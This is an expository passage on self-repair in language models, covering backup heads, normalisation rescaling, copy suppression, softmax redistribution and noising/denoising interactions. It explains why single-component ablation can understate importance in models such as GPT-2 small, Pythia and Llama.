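### Single heads on ordinary text

An entire attention layer is a lot to remove, and factual prompts are only one kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads while their models processed a million tokens of The Pile, a large and varied collection of training text. They worked with GPT-2 and Pythia models and with smaller samples for others, such as Llama-7B. Self-repair, in their definition, is

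$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is replaced with something irrelevant, and the logit falls by 0.2, then self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda also measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model family they tried. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing such a head still caused a small but noticeable loss.

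The amount of compensation also varied widely from token to token. When the same head was removed, later components might compensate for almost nothing on one token and overcompensate on another, raising the right answer's logit above its original value. Some heads in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that had no clear relation to the damage from removing them. No simple correction, such as multiplying every late head's score by three, would recover the direct effects from the ablation scores.

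Rushing and Nanda think that partial repair is less serious for researchers who only want to know which heads belong to a circuit. A few heads have far larger effects than the rest, so they would stand out even if ablation considerably understated those effects. This argument is reasonable for average effects over ordinary text, but it is weaker for narrow tasks, where repair can be nearly complete, as it was when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers.

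### Normalisation

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits come after a head in the last layer. Normalisation alone must therefore be able to offset the removal of a head.

It divides the residual stream by a number $S$, which is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head changes the stream, and $S$ becomes $S'$. The logit used to be the stream's unscaled contribution to the token divided by $S$. Now the head's part of that contribution is missing and the rest is divided by $S'$, so

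$$\text{new logit} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes the stream slightly smaller, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect because it applies to the whole logit, not just the head's share.

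The stream tends to shrink when a component is removed because the components' outputs often point in similar directions. If the rest of the stream has length 10 and a head adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, removing the head reduces the length by only 0.5%. If the vector points the same way as the rest, the length falls from 11 to 10, so the ratio of the old length to the new is 1.1. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this alignment is common when a head strongly promotes the correct token, since other components probably do too.

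Rushing and Nanda checked this on one head of Pythia-160M, using the tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 for 90.66% of tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that model, zero ablation shrank the stream by around 5%. In the example above, that would cancel the loss exactly, since $9.5 / 0.95 = 10$. A slightly larger reduction would raise the logit, and they found cases where zeroing a helpful head raised the right answer's logit.

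Averaged over many layers, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because the percentages for individual tokens were so extreme that Rushing and Nanda counted anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 100 as 100. They point out that the average could therefore also be 30% if normalisation offset the whole effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the others.

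In the formula, rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it cannot change which token ranks first. It restores the size of the winning logit but none of the information the head supplied. Rescaling also matters less for a logit difference. On the name task, where the average difference is 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.07. An experimenter can remove the effect by holding the normalisation at its original scale during the ablation.

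### Later components that stop cancelling

Some components cancel part of what earlier ones write. If a head adds 1 to a token's logit and this causes a later component to subtract 0.7, ablating the head removes both the addition and the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda's definition counts the 0.7 difference as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

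McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out how this happens in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. Take the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components raise the logit of "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love", because the current prediction matches it.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for words such as "war".

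If an experimenter removes the components that predicted "love", the head has no prediction to match, so it doesn't lower one. Matching and lowering predictions in this way accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

On the name task, the name movers predict "John", and the two negative heads lower its logit in response. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and added up the changes in the later heads' contributions. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

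MLP layers cancel signals in a similar way, and Rushing and Nanda traced much of this to a few neurons. When they ablated a late head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Often such a neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, so the few large changes don't fully explain the compensation.

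McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why the reason for a low score matters. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is a component that normally equals the input $u$, and $f$ is whatever later components add. In both of these cases, setting $x$ to 0 leaves $y$ unchanged:

| Later components | Output with $x$ intact | Output with $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel $x$ (always add $-x$) | 0 | 0 |
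| Replace $x$ (add $u$ only when $x$ is missing) | $u$ | $u$ |

In the first case, a score of zero accurately describes $x$'s net contribution, since the network cancels everything $x$ writes. In the second, $x$ supplied the whole output, and the score does not reflect this. Neither the total effect nor the direct effect distinguishes the two cases, because the total effect is zero in both and the direct effect is $u$ in both. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to see how the later components behave in the intact network.

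### Heads that take over

The backup name movers are close to the second case. McDougall and colleagues found that when the name movers copy a name, their output makes the later negative heads attend to that name more and the later backup heads attend to it less. Both kinds of head therefore compensate when the name movers are removed. The negative heads attend to "John" less and stop suppressing it, while the backup heads attend to it more and copy it.

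The signal that suppresses the backup heads is still partly unknown. McDougall and colleagues tested whether it is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "John", since the name movers write in that direction. When they removed only that direction from the name movers' output, most backup heads hardly responded, so they conclude that the backups depend on something else that the name movers write.

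Later work has tried to measure how much of the repair comes from heads taking over and how much from the release of suppression. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablates groups of heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. In GPT-2 XL, with ten such heads removed, components other than the suppression heads supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more removed, those components supplied at least twice as much repair as the release of suppression did. This suggests that the release of suppression explains less of the repair as more heads are removed.

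### Redistribution within an attention head

Compensation can also happen inside a single head. A head calculates an attention score for each earlier position, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values at those positions. Since the weights must add up to 1, lowering the score of one position raises the weights of the others.

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions. The attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Ablating either of the first two scores moves all the weight to the other of the two, and the output is still 1. Ablating both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Each score looks unimportant when ablated alone, and so does anything in earlier layers that helped to produce it.

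Methods based on gradients have the same problem. They estimate importance from how fast the output changes when a score changes slightly. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$, $g_j$ is how much the value there would contribute at full weight, and $\bar g$ is the weighted average of these contributions, the formula of Edin and colleagues simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\,(g_j - \bar g)$$

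where $a_j$ is the score and $z$ the output logit. In the example, $g_1$ and $\bar g$ are both 1, so the gradient is zero.

To see whether this happens in real language models, Edin and colleagues looked for cases where several positions contributed substantially to a head's output, then ablated the two highest attention scores separately and together. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a fact-checking task, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, as in the three-position example. They reported similar self-repair in other models. They estimated these effects from the attention calculation itself, without running the later layers, to exclude other mechanisms. The test therefore shows that redistribution is common, but not how much it changes a model's final answers.

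GIM, short for "gradient interaction modifications", is their proposed correction. It leaves the model's predictions alone and changes only how it calculates the gradients:

- It halves the attention scores before applying softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly. Suppose the scores are 5, 5 and 0 and the values are again 1, 1 and 0. The third position normally gets a weight of 0.003, and the gradient for the first score is only 0.002. Halving the scores raises the third weight to 0.04, and the gradient grows at least fivefold.
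- It treats the scale of each normalisation as fixed, which avoids the repair described earlier.
- Where the network multiplies two quantities together, it divides the gradient by two, so that they share the credit.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven language models and six data sets. They ranked the words of each input by importance, replaced the highest-ranked words with spaces one by one, and measured the average fall in the model's output as a fraction of its original value. A better ranking should produce a larger fall. On the fact-checking task with Llama-3.2 1B, the fall was 0.62 for GIM, 0.60 for its closest competitor, AttnLRP, and 0.39 for a plain gradient method. GIM did best in most combinations of model and data set, but with Qwen-2.5 1.5B on the same task, it scored 0.51 and AttnLRP scored 0.61.

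For components inside Llama-3.2 1B, GIM did better than the alternatives in early layers, while integrated gradients, an older method, had a slight advantage in middle and late ones. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving the scores affects the gradients in other ways, so the improvement may not come from correcting for self-repair. They could not explain why halving the scores sometimes made the results worse for Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

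### Is self-repair a function or a by-product?

A network could have learned to repair itself, or the repair could be a side effect of mechanisms that do something else. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, since it trains networks to cope with missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout isn't necessary. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout. Dropout could still strengthen self-repair in models that use it.

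A network trained without dropout has no obvious use for backups. Nobody ablates its heads in normal use, so spare heads would seem to waste capacity. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break a component, which would reward robustness during training even if it has no use afterwards. They do not test this conjecture.

Some of these mechanisms can be explained without assuming that repair is useful. Normalisation rescales whatever it receives, and softmax weights always add up to 1. Copy suppression is useful in the intact network because it reduces errors from naive copying. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct contribution of one such head, 10.7, was enough to change GPT-2 small from overconfident on balance to underconfident. They don't know why these heads form, but preventing overconfidence or naive copying would be enough to explain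 them.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes the related argument that components that oppose a signal already do so in the intact network, rather than starting in response to deletion. On the name task, all seven heads that fit the paper's proposed rule oppose the signal in this way.

Rushing and Nanda suspect that many other cases of self-repair could also come from the unnatural states that ablation creates. They first assumed that the models repaired themselves by design, but became more cautious after discovering the role of normalisation. They don't claim that all self-repair is a by-product of ablation, and backup heads are the hardest kind to explain this way.

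#### The iterative inference hypothesis

This hypothesis could explain backup heads without supposing that they exist to replace missing heads. It holds that the residual stream carries an estimate of the answer, and that many layers reduce the error remaining in it. In Rushing and Nanda's account of the name task, an earlier component writes a signal to copy a name, which several later heads can act on. The earliest of these heads copies the name and also writes a signal that the task is done, which keeps the others inactive. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal to copy remains, and the next capable head copies the name.

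Several observations fit this account. The backup name movers are mostly in later layers than the name movers, and Rushing and Nanda sometimes found them moving names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names. They also found heads that respond to their own output. In GPT-2 medium, adding one head's output back into its input reduced its contribution, and adding more reduced it further, as expected if the head writes a signal that its task is complete.

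The experiment that transferred the residual stream is weaker evidence than it looks. As Rushing and Nanda note, it amounts to zeroing every attention and MLP layer between the two sets of heads, so it could create unnatural states of its own.

Some evidence also counts against applying the hypothesis to the whole network. Rushing and Nanda report, though only anecdotally, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have backups. In the name task, S-inhibition heads use the output of earlier heads, and name movers use the output of the S-inhibition heads. A later layer cannot easily repeat one step in this sequence. Some heads also show no consistent change in their contribution when they receive their own output. The hypothesis may therefore describe tasks that many heads can do separately, such as copying a name, and not computations that need several steps in order.

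Self-repair cannot settle whether the iterative inference hypothesis is right, because it is the observation that the hypothesis is meant to explain. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) nevertheless counts it as support. Independent evidence is more useful, such as the earlier work cited in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), in which transformers tolerated having their layers swapped. That result is easier to explain if neighbouring layers do similar work than if each has a fixed place in a sequence.

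#### Which component deserves the credit?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether an ablated component or the later components that restore the output are responsible for the answer. Edin and colleagues argue that the credit should go to whatever contributed before anyone intervened. In their analogy, two soldiers in a firing squad shoot at once, and either shot would kill the prisoner. Each soldier is responsible, even though taking away one shot would not save the prisoner. By contrast, if Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer had no one shot him in 1914, cancer still did not cause his death.

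This rule is the right one for finding out what a network uses to calculate its answer. It gives credit to both positions in the softmax example and to the name movers, but none to a backup that was inactive on that prompt. Some of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small already raised the logit difference slightly before the ablation, so they should get a little credit for that effect, but none for its increase afterwards.

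## Is this the same effect that misleads feature rankings?

Ablating a name mover in GPT-2 small, like deleting the temperature column from the bicycle data, can produce a low score because something else makes up for the loss. In leave-one-out with refitting, training makes up for it by giving more weight to a correlated feature. An ablated network gets no further training, so another component can compensate only if the network's existing weights produce that response.

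Correlation is therefore a poor guide to masking inside a network. Two components can have perfectly correlated outputs without either masking the other, because masking depends on how later layers combine those outputs.

### Retraining a network after removing part of it

The closest counterpart of leave-one-out inside a network is to remove some of its parts and then train the rest. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, did this with three image classifiers. They ranked every weight by absolute size and divided the ranking into ten equal bands. They then held one band at zero while training the remaining weights for 20 more passes through the data. They call each weight a "neuron", although a neuron in the usual sense has many weights.

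The two larger networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, recovered almost all their accuracy after losing any band of weights except the largest tenth. Chen and colleagues then divided that tenth more finely and found that lasting damage came only from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%.

A network that recovers after losing some of its weights may still have been using them before. In a separate test on ResNet-18, Chen and colleagues added the same small constant to every weight in the second-largest tenth, without retraining. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell by 14.7 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for a random tenth of the weights. Yet the network could do without the same band once the other weights were trained further. The difference between the results with and without retraining resembles the one between a leave-one-out score of 0.19 and a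 permutation score of 2, although the two tests on ResNet-18 also changed the weights in different ways.

Deleting weights differs from deleting a feature, which can remove information that no other feature contains. The data stays intact when weights are deleted, so the remaining weights can often relearn what the deleted ones did. Retraining after deleting a component therefore tests whether the rest of the network can learn that component's function, not whether the component carried unique information.

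A network might also fail to recover because it has too few weights left. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the lasting damage from removing the top tenth, though it is a less plausible explanation for the result in the narrow band around the top 0.1%. They give no variance estimates. Results for single weights in image classifiers also may not carry over to attention heads in language models.

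### Two units with the same signal

A small example shows what masking requires without retraining. Let $s$ be 1 on a normal input and 0 on an altered one. Two units, $a$ and $b$, can both signal $s$, and the network's output should equal $s$.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two ways to test a unit. Noising runs the network on the normal input but gives the unit the value it has on the altered input. If the output falls, the unit's normal value was necessary. Denoising runs the network on the altered input but gives the unit its normal value. If the output rises to its normal level, that value was sufficient. Resample ablation with a chosen replacement is a form of noising.

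The results depend on how the network combines the units:

| How the units produce the output | Loss from noising $a$, $b$ | Gain from denoising $a$, $b$ | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging: $(a + b)/2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Saturation: $\min(1, a + b)$ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Backup: $a + b$, but $b$ signals $s$ only when $a$ is 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Both needed: $a \times b$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

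With averaging, noising reveals both units even though they carry identical information, because each supplies half the output and the frozen network cannot give the other more weight. If a hundred units were averaged, each would score only 0.01, which might be hard to distinguish from random variation. The scores would still add up to 1, so the individual contributions would be small but not masked.

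With saturation, either unit alone can bring the output to its maximum, so removing one changes nothing. In the backup case, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0 on the normal input. Noising $a$ switches $b$ on, so the output stays at 1. Noising $b$ replaces one zero with another, so the output doesn't change. Denoising doesn't detect $b$ either, because $b$'s normal value is 0.

Units $a$ and $b$ are perfectly correlated in three of the four cases, but masking occurs in only one of those, saturation. In the backup case, $b$ is always 0 unless someone intervenes, so it isn't correlated with anything, yet it completely masks $a$. A search for correlated outputs would flag the harmless averaging case and miss the backup.

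*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of part of this table. It describes circuits as combinations of ADDER, OR and AND gates, which correspond to averaging, saturation and the case where both units are needed. Noising and denoising both recover every part of an ADDER gate, but only noising recovers every part of an AND gate, and only denoising recovers every part of an OR gate. Running both tests can therefore recover every part of all three.

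Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates too. The comparison fits saturation better than it fits a backup that contributes nothing in the normal run, because denoising finds both parts of an OR gate but misses such a backup. Some backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute a little even when nothing is ablated, so denoising can detect them.

Saturation doesn't mislead permutation importance in the same way. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are input features, both 1 when the signal is present and 0 when it is absent. The signal is present in half the examples, and the model computes $\min(1, a + b)$. When the signal is present, shuffling $a$ doesn't change the output, because $b$ is still 1. When the signal is absent, shuffling sometimes changes $a$ to 1, and the model wrongly outputs 1. This happens in a quarter of all examples, so with squared error each feature scores 0.25. Shuffling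 the two together gives 0.5, which equals the sum of their individual scores.

The difference comes from the choice of examples. Permutation importance averages over examples with and without the signal, so some cases work like noising and others like denoising. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, every prompt called for a name, so the test covered only noising.

### When the measure hides a contribution

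Even if the units' outputs add up, the measure applied to the sum can make each unit look unimportant. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and two components each add 3 to the logit difference in favor of the right one, giving it a probability of 0.998. Removing either component lowers that probability by only 0.045, but removing both lowers it by about 0.5. Measured in logits, removing either component lowers the difference by 3 and removing both lowers it by 6, so the separate losses add up to the joint loss.

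Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, gives a more extreme example, in which the only measure is whether the model's decision changes. In a version with three components, the model adds their values to 0.5 and decides by the sign of the total:

| Values of the three components | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 (the input under test) | −1 | negative |
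| 1, 1, 1 (another input) | 3.5 | positive |
| 1, −0.5, −0.5 (one value copied from the other input) | 0.5 | positive |
| 0, −0.5, −0.5 (one component set to zero) | −0.5 | negative |
| 0, 0, 0 (all three set to zero) | 0.5 | positive |

Copying in any one component's value changes the decision, but zeroing any one does not. No component responds to the loss of another, so this is not self-repair, although the pattern looks similar. Part of the difference arises because copying moves the total by 1.5, while zeroing moves it by only 0.5. The rest arises because the decision changes only when the total crosses a threshold. An experimenter who looked at the total instead of the decision would see every component's contribution.

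### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long discussed cases like these. Under a simple counterfactual test, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses how two well-known problems with this test apply to neural networks.

The saturation case is one of overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient at the same time. In Edin and colleagues' firing squad example, either of the two shots would have been enough to kill the prisoner, so the test implies that neither did.

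In preemption, one cause acts first and keeps the other from having any effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle before Billy's can. This is the backup case, and Mueller cites backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples in neural networks.

Simple ablation can miss a preempting cause. Mueller says that it would find this cause, and that only the backup stays hidden until someone removes the preempting one. But by Mueller's own description, the bottle breaks even without Suzy's throw. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that overdetermination and preemption both defeat a test of one cause at a time. In the table, too, noising $a$ has no effect in the backup case.

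Ablation finds a preempting component only if other components don't fully compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that compensation is usually partial, and that even the 30% of the effect that remained in the Hydra effect experiments is enough to notice.

Another remedy, proposed by Halpern, is to hold some other variables fixed during the test. *A Computationally Feasible Framework* gives the example of Alice, whom a lender rejects because of her gender without checking her credit. Her credit is also bad, so if her gender alone had been different, the lender would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. But if the test holds fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, changing her gender changes the decision, which reveals the role of her gender.

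In the backup case, the remedy keeps $b$ at its normal value of 0 while removing $a$, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Measurements of direct effects work in much the same way. Wang and colleagues first found the name movers by preventing other heads from responding to the change. The remedy doesn't help with saturation, because $b$ is normally 1, which is enough to keep the output at its maximum.

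### The interaction inside a noising score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how to measure these effects in a real network. For each component, they compare the outputs of four runs:

| | Component has its normal value | Component has its altered value |
|---|---|---|
| Network runs on the normal input | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ |
| Network runs on the altered input | $Y_3$ | $Y_4$ |

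The noising effect is $Y_1 - Y_2$, and the denoising effect is $Y_3 - Y_4$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, a term from the statistical study of causal pathways. The difference between the two is the interaction, so

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{pure indirect effect} + \text{interaction}$$

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. In the earlier table, the interaction for $a$ is 0 with averaging, −1 with saturation or a backup, and +1 when both units are needed. A negative interaction lowers the noising score, and a positive one raises it.

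The interaction is zero if everything after the component is affine, meaning that it only takes weighted sums and adds constants. A given change in the component then changes the output by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. Transformers are not affine, because normalisation, softmax and the MLP neurons are nonlinear.

To see how bending creates an interaction, suppose the output is the square of the sum of the component's value and everything else. The altered input sets both to 0, and the normal input sets both to 1. Denoising the component raises the output from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. Noising it lowers the output from 4 to 1, a loss of 3, so the interaction is 2. The general formula is

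$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B$$

$\delta_M$ is the change in the component between the two inputs, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that reaches later layers by another route. $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, which measures curvature, averaged over the region between the four runs. In the example, the formula gives $1 \times 2 \times 1 = 2$. The interaction is small when the two inputs are very similar or when the later computation is nearly linear between them.

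Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of name prompts. Each altered prompt had the same template as the normal one but contained three unrelated names. The table shows the average effects on the logit difference for six of the heads:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
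| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.794 | 0.991 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 ranks first among the 144 heads by denoising but only twelfth by noising, because the interaction cancels almost nine tenths of its effect. Removing head 9.6 raises the logit difference, so an experimenter who used only noising would conclude that this name mover harms the task.

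Ranking heads by denoising would create the opposite problem. Induction head 5.5 helps detect that a name occurs twice, but the altered prompts contain no repeated name. Restoring the head's output in those prompts has almost no effect because the later heads still lack other information they need. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 does by denoising.

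A negative interaction doesn't prove that a head has a backup or is one. The four backup name movers that behave much like name movers all have negative interactions. But for three of the four, ablating the name movers first hardly changed how much ablating the head itself mattered. Wang and colleagues had found that backup heads contribute more after such an ablation, but they measured direct effects and used mean ablation, so both results can be correct.

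### How often do the rankings disagree?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the noising and denoising rankings on several tasks. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
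| Indirect object | the two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | not broken down here | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years | the starting year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years | the starting year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

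The rankings agree when the prompts are very similar, as the formula predicts. The low rank correlations may exaggerate the disagreement about important heads, because they count every head equally. On a narrow task, many heads have effects close to zero, and their order means little. Still, some of the largest changes in GPT-2 small involve the name movers themselves.

Using more similar prompts reduces the interaction, but it also changes what the experiment can detect. When the two names swap places, the altered prompt still contains a repeated name, so heads that detect the repetition behave much as before. None of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 under noising, even though one of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the altered prompt has three unrelated names.

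The interaction is also missing from most models researchers use to check their methods. Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know exactly what each component does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 Tracr programs from InterpBench, a collection of such models. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs.

Tracr gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each later operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines a component's output with something else that differs between the two inputs, as when it compares two counts. Otherwise the effects are additive. A method that ignores interactions could therefore find every component in most of these test models and still miss important heads in GPT-2. Mueller recommends building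 test models that include overdetermination and preemption, which would expose this weakness.

### Does masking change which components look important?

Rushing and Nanda's argument that the most important heads stand out despite partial repair depends on how unequal the heads' effects are. If one head has an effect of 10 and another an effect of 1, the first still scores higher after losing 70% of its effect. If the effects were 3 and 1, the same loss would reverse their order. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that borderline components could fall on the wrong side of a cutoff if some have more of their effect repaired than others.

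The name task supports both the argument and the caveat. Head 9.9 has three times the denoising effect of head 10.0 but a smaller noising effect, because the interaction cancels 89% of head 9.9's effect and 54% of head 10.0's. Both heads still rank in the top 26 by noising, as do three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers, so an experimenter who kept the top 26 would find most of these components. But 26 comes from Wang and colleagues' earlier search. An experimenter without it would have to choose a cutoff some other way, and requiring an effect of at least 0.3 logits, for example, would exclude head 9.9.

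Mueller worries that ablating one component at a time may systematically miss certain kinds of information, because networks may store some kinds redundantly more often than others. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help predict the names of countries. On a narrow set of prompts, either neuron might be enough for the prediction, in which case ablating them one at a time would miss both. Scoring components on a continuous scale doesn't remove the problem, because researchers usually apply a cutoff to decide which ones to keep.

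It is less clear how common such cases are. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks, but treats it as a practical difficulty that better experiments can handle. Mueller agrees that redundancy is common, but wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller also wrote that year that the effects of separate causes often add together, which would leave each cause detectable.

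More recent evidence is mixed. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of 12 neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and finding it requires first identifying the main character, Simba. Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with their values from a simpler question about the main character, which often changed the model's answer to "Simba".

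Yavuz repeated this for all 4,096 subsets of each group. The effects were close to additive, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than the chosen threshold. On average, a subset's effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects, whereas masking would have made it larger than the sum.

In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. A threshold could explain this without two redundant mechanisms. If the model only slightly prefers "Scar", many different small changes to its logits are enough to change its answer. Such pairs of subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, and in 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the comparison is exploratory.

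*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a result closer to Mueller's concern. Ablating single units in a trained language model changed its predictions by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.1% of a token's probability. Ablating a whole block of units did more damage than the sum of the separate ablations. The paper concludes that the units were redundant, not irrelevant. The extra damage doesn't show that any unit responded to the loss of another, because a probability-based measure can also produce it.

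Redundancy also affects which circuit a search returns. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if the network performs almost as well with only that circuit left, and describes tasks for which a model has two faithful circuits that barely overlap. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* proves that a faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, so OR gates can produce such circuits. A network with ten two-input OR gates would have 1,024 equally small faithful circuits, one for each way of choosing the inputs. Finding one of them would not show that the network ignores the other inputs.

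Yavuz's additive results are the best support here for Rushing and Nanda's view, but Yavuz chose the 12 neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, and acknowledges that this favours neurons that matter on their own. A neuron whose effect was completely masked by another would probably not have been chosen, so we can't infer much from these results about how many components single ablation misses.

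## Can removing several components together find what single removals miss?

If one component can stand in for another, removing both should reveal that the network relies on them, even when removing only one does not. Shuffling ten copies of an input column together likewise restored the importance that shuffling them separately had diluted. With components, the hard part is knowing which ones to remove together.

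### Interactions among pairs and larger sets

Let $L(a)$ be the performance lost when an experimenter ablates component $a$, and $L(a,b)$ the loss from ablating $a$ and $b$ together. Their interaction is

$$I(a,b) = L(a,b) - L(a) - L(b)$$

A positive interaction means that removing both components together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Since $L(a,b) - L(b)$ is the damage from removing $a$ once $b$ is gone, the interaction is also how much $a$'s effect grows when $b$ is removed. The interaction in a noising score, by contrast, is between one component and everything else that changed with the input.

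For three components, we also subtract the interactions of the pairs:

$$I(a,b,c) = L(a,b,c) - L(a) - L(b) - L(c) - I(a,b) - I(a,c) - I(b,c)$$

Larger sets follow the same pattern. Suppose any one of three units is enough to produce an output of 1. Removing one or two of them doesn't change the output, but removing all three lowers it by 1. Every pair then has an interaction of 0, while the three together have an interaction of 1, so a search over pairs would find nothing.

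Testing every set of heads quickly becomes impossible as the sets get larger. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million sets of four. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating each head in turn on 48 prompts took 2.9 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, all the pairs would take under four minutes, the triples under three hours and the sets of four about four days. But the three name movers and eight backup name movers make up a set of 11, and testing all sets of that size would take about six million years. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the triples alone would take about a year.

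### Conditional co-ablation

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* narrows the search by starting from components whose role is already known. On the name task, it works like this:

1. Choose the known set, such as the three name movers.
2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads by itself and record how the logits of all tokens change.
3. Ablate the known set. Then ablate each of the other heads as well, one at a time, and record the further change.
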